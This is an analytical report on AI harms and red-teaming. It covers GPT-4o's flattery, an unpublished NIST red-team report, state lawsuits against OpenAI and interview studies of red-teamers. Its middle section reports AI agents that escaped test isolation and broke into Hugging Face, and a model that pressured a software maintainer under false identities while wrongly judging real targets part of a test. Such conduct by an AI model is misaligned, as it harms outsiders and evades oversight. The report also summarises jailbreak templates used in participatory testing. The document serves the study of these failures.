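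OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block a release over a behaviour problem even when the metrics looked good. That would give more weight to the kind of warning its expert testers had raised. The case fits the pattern Pi and colleagues found in disputes that were resolved quickly, because the fault was obvious, one company was responsible and it could easily restore the old version.

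Withdrawing the update may have removed only the most visible part of the problem. The AI Incident Database has since added an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a man's delusions before he attempted suicide in March 2025, a month before the update.

### A red-team report that NIST did not publish

In October 2024, a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI, through ARIA, the programme behind the later pilot with meal and travel planners. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a tool that generates video avatars. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that the teams had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, including by leaking personal data, but that NIST had never published its report.

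The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance on the risks of generative AI, which the teams used to plan their attacks. They found some of its risk categories too vague to apply. That finding could have helped any company using the guidance.

Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told *Wired* that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. NIST did not respond to its request for comment. Staff from the companies took part in the exercise and may have fixed the problems they saw. But other developers could not learn from the findings, and people whose data such systems might leak could not find out that anyone had demonstrated the problem.

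The following July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for events where academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. The unpublished report would have been a useful starting point for those events.

### When a safety test affects outsiders

In July 2026, two tests of what AI agents could do in cyber-attacks affected people and companies that had not agreed to take part.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave agents a puzzle on a simulated computer network. It left them connected to the internet and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents acting against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer.

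The maintainer rejected the code. The institute's security team separately noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and ended the tests within roughly an hour. The team found the traffic through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had been slow to reconsider as models improved.

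*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Its suspicion that it was being tested may have made it behave worse towards real people rather than more cautiously.

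UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but the maintainer had to deal with a false contributor, and GitHub, which hosts the project, had to help clean up what the agent had left behind and notify users. A test meant to help prevent harm therefore placed a small burden on outsiders. The institute has since begun restricting internet access in these tests and building monitors that can stop a running agent.

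The attack on Hugging Face did more harm to outsiders. OpenAI was running a difficult security test on unreleased models when agents got around the controls that were supposed to keep them offline. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face's systems, took control of servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were mostly looking for answers to the test.

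In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. When agents caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not understand the significance of those messages, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day. Its staff had noticed the problem, but the information had not reached the people who could have stopped the tests.

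OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In an August letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a group of state attorneys general accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that the test environment was isolated. OpenAI says that it had tested the environment, and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Both accounts could be accurate, because testing can miss such flaws.

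While defending itself against the attack, Hugging Face tried to use a model from a leading AI laboratory. Fortune (2026) reported that the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, which were meant to protect the public from attackers, slowed the company's response. Hugging Face then switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

OpenAI paused part of its training programme, isolated its tests more strictly and extended its monitoring. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic searched its records and confirmed four incidents in which an outside partner's tests had accidentally connected Claude to the internet, although Claude had been told it was offline.

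These cases are a better argument for making testers pay for the damage they cause than for abandoning such tests. Without the tests, developers might first have seen the same behaviour in a released product. If OpenAI had expected to cover all of Hugging Face's costs, it would have had a stronger reason to switch on monitors it already owned.

Outsiders may also hear about only some of these events. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classes 2% of recorded incidents as happening before deployment. Harm from released products is probably much more common, but an accident inside a laboratory can go unrecorded unless the laboratory or the victim announces it.

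### Lawsuits as late redress

The Hugging Face attack soon became a legal matter. Fifteen states had joined the August letter, according to the Iowa Attorney General, and later that month the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI. On 14 October, eight states sued the company separately: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had filed the first state suit in June.

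The October suits rely on consumer protection law. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. They also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue agents that hacked other companies and of misleading the public about how well it tests for safety. Idaho's complaint describes an externality, alleging that OpenAI's revenues "have come at great cost to the public".

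OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, quotes a spokesperson's promise to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI also said that its version for teenagers reduces exposure to content about self-harm and violence, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. The allegations concern a minority of users who came to harm, so average use does not answer them. OpenAI also told reporters that it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident.

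No court has ruled on these claims. The incidents in the suits may all have happened before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced the version for teenagers. The states doubt that this version is any safer. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of the version's protections did not work as intended.

A lawsuit can expose a harm as well as remedy it, because each side can demand the other's internal documents. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of suppressing safety warnings from its staff. Outsiders would struggle to check that accusation without a court's help. But fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to disclose less, which is one reason to make disclosure compulsory.

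The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Safeguards would mainly protect future users, and penalties often go to the state. A recent settlement by Meta suggests that such suits can succeed. In August 2026 the company agreed to settle with nearly every state for $18 billion over harm to children and promised stronger protections on Facebook and Instagram, though its competitors did not have to adopt them.

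The 400 benefits claimants could expect less help from a case like this. They never bought or used the model, so a law against deceiving consumers is a poor fit. The agency would be the most likely defendant, and in the United States a state's attorney general usually defends the state's agencies in court, so the claimants would probably need a legal aid group willing to sue for them.

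## What practitioners and affected communities report

Courts address harms after they have happened. The people who test AI systems before release and the people those systems will affect could catch some harms sooner. Researchers have interviewed both groups about what makes this difficult.

### How dataset builders choose what to test

Many red-teamers start from a dataset of harmful prompts that someone else wrote, so the people who build these datasets influence which harms other testers look for. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse these datasets. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. None reported working with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming, although some saw the need. One pointed out that only a specialist can judge whether a model's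 instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

Twenty of the 22 participants treated red-teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts for ones that make a model fail. They wanted to find many varied failures and often didn't specify who would be hurt. Their choices still gave some potential victims more attention than others. One participant concentrated on illegal activities because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe, though fake stories can also hurt people other than the user. Another participant's team built a dataset about stigma and kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

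The ten who reused existing datasets usually accepted the definitions of harm that came with them. Anyone testing a benefits system with such datasets would probably find many prompts about bombs and hate speech but none about irregular income.

Only three of the 22 interviewees worked in industry, and the researchers had favoured people whose datasets were widely downloaded or cited. The interviews are therefore a better guide to academic research than to what companies do in private.

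### When managers do not want a finding

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China, including company staff, contractors and university researchers. Eleven described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding could mean expensive changes and a late launch.

One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the engineers defending the system) win. Another red-teamer's group broke into a weather-forecasting system and paused its sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and managers angrily ordered the group to stop attacking. In both cases, people who knew about the problem and had the power to act on it restrained the testers instead.

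Regulation did not necessarily make the tests more thorough. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would go after the least compliant one. A law that requires red-teaming can produce tests like these unless someone also checks their quality.

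Red-teamers gave vague answers when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, and few had used research on actual users to decide which harms to look for. Expert advice did not always make up for this lack of research. Psychologists helped one company build a therapy chatbot, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when it gave them standard psychological questionnaires. The company also arranged for a counsellor to follow up with test users who showed signs of distress.

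Red-teamers often had little standing in their organisations. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies offered testers no formal psychological support. One woman said her managers had gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

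These are individual accounts, and the researchers found some participants through other participants. The accounts show how an organisation can suppress a warning, but not how many organisations do.

### What outside readers want from a model card

For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 potential readers of model cards and similar documents between July and October 2023. All worked on AI policy, 13 of them in civil-society organisations and six in law or regulation. Each chose a type of document, such as a model card, system card or datasheet, and commented aloud while reading a completed example.

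The readers valued such documents but thought that companies wrote them mainly to suit themselves. One reader welcomed the attention paid to unequal error rates since *Gender Shades*, but worried that inaccuracy would become the only harm anyone considered: "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." A welfare organisation might similarly object to the benefits agency scoring claimants at all, however low the error rate.

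They also suspected that companies publish cards for their most presentable models and say little about the ones that most need outside criticism. A lawyer who read about a program for detecting emotion in text thought its stated limitations were too serious for disclosure to justify selling it. Others objected to wording that made customers responsible for using a system safely.

Several readers wanted details that model cards normally leave out, including who defined the problem, what policy choices lay behind technical settings and how much data labellers earned. For example, the sample card for the benefits screener lists the cut-off score of 40, but not who chose it or how they weighed wrongful refusals against wrongful payments.

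Most of the 19 participants were in the United States. The researchers worked for Microsoft at the time, and some people they approached refused to take part in research funded by a technology company, so the harshest critics may be missing. The study also did not check participants' opinions about why companies publish these documents against the companies' own records.

### Testing a model for prejudice against oneself

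People who expect to be harmed by a system can also test it themselves. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* describes a study in which researchers in South Korea recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term, and people who attended them can face prejudice in hiring, friendship and marriage. The researchers excluded seven of the 117 people who expressed interest because their answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma.

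After 20 minutes of training, each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express prejudice against people from regional universities. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Because participants scored their own attempts, the 63% success rate cannot be compared with rates from other red-team exercises.

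The researchers supplied general templates, such as asking the model to play a prejudiced character, and participants filled them in with situations they knew. One had worked as a private tutor and heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the model to imagine a parent interviewing a tutor from a regional university and then gossiping about the tutor to a friend. The model's output included insults he had not supplied, describing the tutor as shabby and lacking in confidence. Another participant asked the model to play a best friend giving advice about a blind date, then reused the approach with a senior manager awaiting a new recruit.

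Participants also used their own discomfort as a guide. If an answer reminded them of a real slight, they pressed the model further on that point. Some answers they judged harmful contained no insults but treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it through personal effort. A filter for abusive words would probably have passed those answers.

The researchers surveyed participants immediately before and after the task. In the table, the size of each change is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes.

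| Measure | Direction | Size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | Yes |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | Yes |
| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to judge them by their university) | Rose | 0.71 | Yes |
| Group esteem (how they valued their group and thought others valued it) | Fell | 0.47 | Barely |
| Personal self-esteem | Fell | 0.27 | No |
| Positive feelings | Fell | 0.08 | No |

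Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. One participant found the prejudice hard to dismiss because the model had learned from so many people, and said "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". A man whose attacks never worked felt ashamed of having tried so hard to get a chatbot to call him inferior.

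Most participants nevertheless described the experience as worthwhile, and 14 of the 20 wanted more than 45 minutes. In interviews afterwards, they said they felt competent and felt they were protecting others from the same background. Several had thought of AI only as a source of help and were surprised by how easily they could steer it. They planned to trust chatbots less and to warn other people. One woman felt both hurt by the answers and proud of her successful attack.

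### What the Korean study can and cannot show

Since only 45 minutes separated the two surveys, the session almost certainly caused most of the rise in distress. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell which part of the session was responsible. It could have been prejudice against the participants' own group, offensive text of any kind, or the strain of a difficult, timed task. Answering questions about stigma twice may also have made people more conscious of it. A stronger study would randomly assign some people to attack a stereotype about another group, and others to an equally demanding task with harmless content.

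Participants took the second survey before a breathing exercise and a debriefing, and the researchers did not follow up with them. The study therefore cannot show whether the distress faded within the hour or lasted for weeks.

The results for esteem are less certain than those for distress. A fall in group esteem this large would appear by chance almost 5% of the time, and group esteem was one of six main measures. The researchers suggest that participants may have protected their personal self-esteem by seeing their pain as a contribution to others. But personal self-esteem also fell slightly on average, and a sample of 20 is too small to rule out a drop as large as the one in group esteem.

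The evidence for a greater sense of agency comes only from the interviews. The researchers didn't measure agency before the task, and many participants had volunteered because they wanted to learn about AI's dangers. People outside the targeted group didn't attempt the same attacks, so this study, like the earlier experiments on tester identity, cannot show that members of the group find more failures than others would.

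### Should the public help shape systems?

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) argues that inviting people to test a finished system gives them too little influence. The report, published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. At such events, people's concerns become examples for training or filtering a model whose purpose others have already decided. The report calls for the public to influence systems still in development, and for developers to treat everyday experiences of harm as evidence early on.

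In the benefits example, claimants who knew how the agency had treated seasonal workers could have objected to training the model on the agency's old decisions when the developer could still change the data cheaply. A claimant who joined a red team just before release could find the resulting errors, but the agency would already have paid for the model. Even professional testers told Singh and colleagues that they often did not know what companies had done with their findings.

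An AI governance expert who had helped organise a public event took the opposite view, arguing that the public has no interest in design details and that "they just want to be protected". That seems right about the choice of algorithm but less convincing about the choice of cut-off score, which determines how many eligible people lose their benefits to stop others being overpaid.

Organisers also said that experts are expensive to assemble and train, while low-paid crowdworkers may rush. The Korean researchers paid their 20 participants $38 each, or $760 in total, but also needed staff to screen, train and monitor them. An agency saving $500,000 could afford a similar exercise, but a small developer whose product affects dozens of communities might not be able to afford one for each. One interviewee suggested that governments and foundations pay, which would also make testers less dependent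 on developers.

Developers usually want testers to sign confidentiality agreements before seeing unfinished work, but these agreements can discourage the reports that developers need. Some contractors chose not to raise a safety problem with the company that had hired them because doing so might have prevented them from discussing it publicly later. An agreement could protect code and personal data while leaving testers free to describe any harm they found.

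A small panel also cannot represent everyone. Seasonal workers who had recently moved had the highest rate of wrongful refusals, but if the benefits agency picked 20 eligible claimants at random, there would be a 63% chance that none came from that group. The agency would do better to invite people from groups it had reason to worry about, and to check a sample of real decisions for groups it had missed.

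Taking part can also be a burden. A student at the DEF CON event feared that companies were using these events to harvest data from people who did not properly understand what they were agreeing to. A participant at another event thought the material would overwhelm beginners. The Korean study identifies psychological harm as a further concern, although a claimant who enters invented work histories is less likely to encounter abuse than someone testing for hate speech. The Korean researchers let participants stop at any time with full pay. They also recommend counting a model's protective answers as achievements, so that testers can succeed without getting the model to insult them.

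### An assessment with power over the outcome

An organisation can consult affected people and still ignore them. In a well-known case from outside AI, the affected people could not easily be ignored. The Squamish Nation, an Indigenous people in British Columbia, carried out its own environmental assessment of Woodfibre LNG, a gas-export plant proposed for its traditional territory, alongside the government reviews. In 2015 the Nation set 25 conditions for its consent, then approved the project under a legally binding agreement.

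The company had planned to cool the plant with seawater and return the warmed water to Howe Sound, where people feared for the herring and other marine life. Through the assessment, the Nation had secured a say over the cooling system. It chose air cooling, and the company changed the design. Some members of the Nation still opposed the plant.

People claiming benefits lack the Nation's government, legal advisers and claim to the land, so a public agency would have to give them comparable power by rule or contract. It could set up a panel of claimants and welfare advisers, pay for independent technical help, and require the panel's approval before the model handled real claims. The panel might insist that caseworkers decide every seasonal worker's claim, or withhold approval until the gap in wrongful refusals fell below two percentage points. If managers could overrule the panel whenever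 a launch was running late, it would have little more power than the Chinese red-teamers whose bosses told them to stop.
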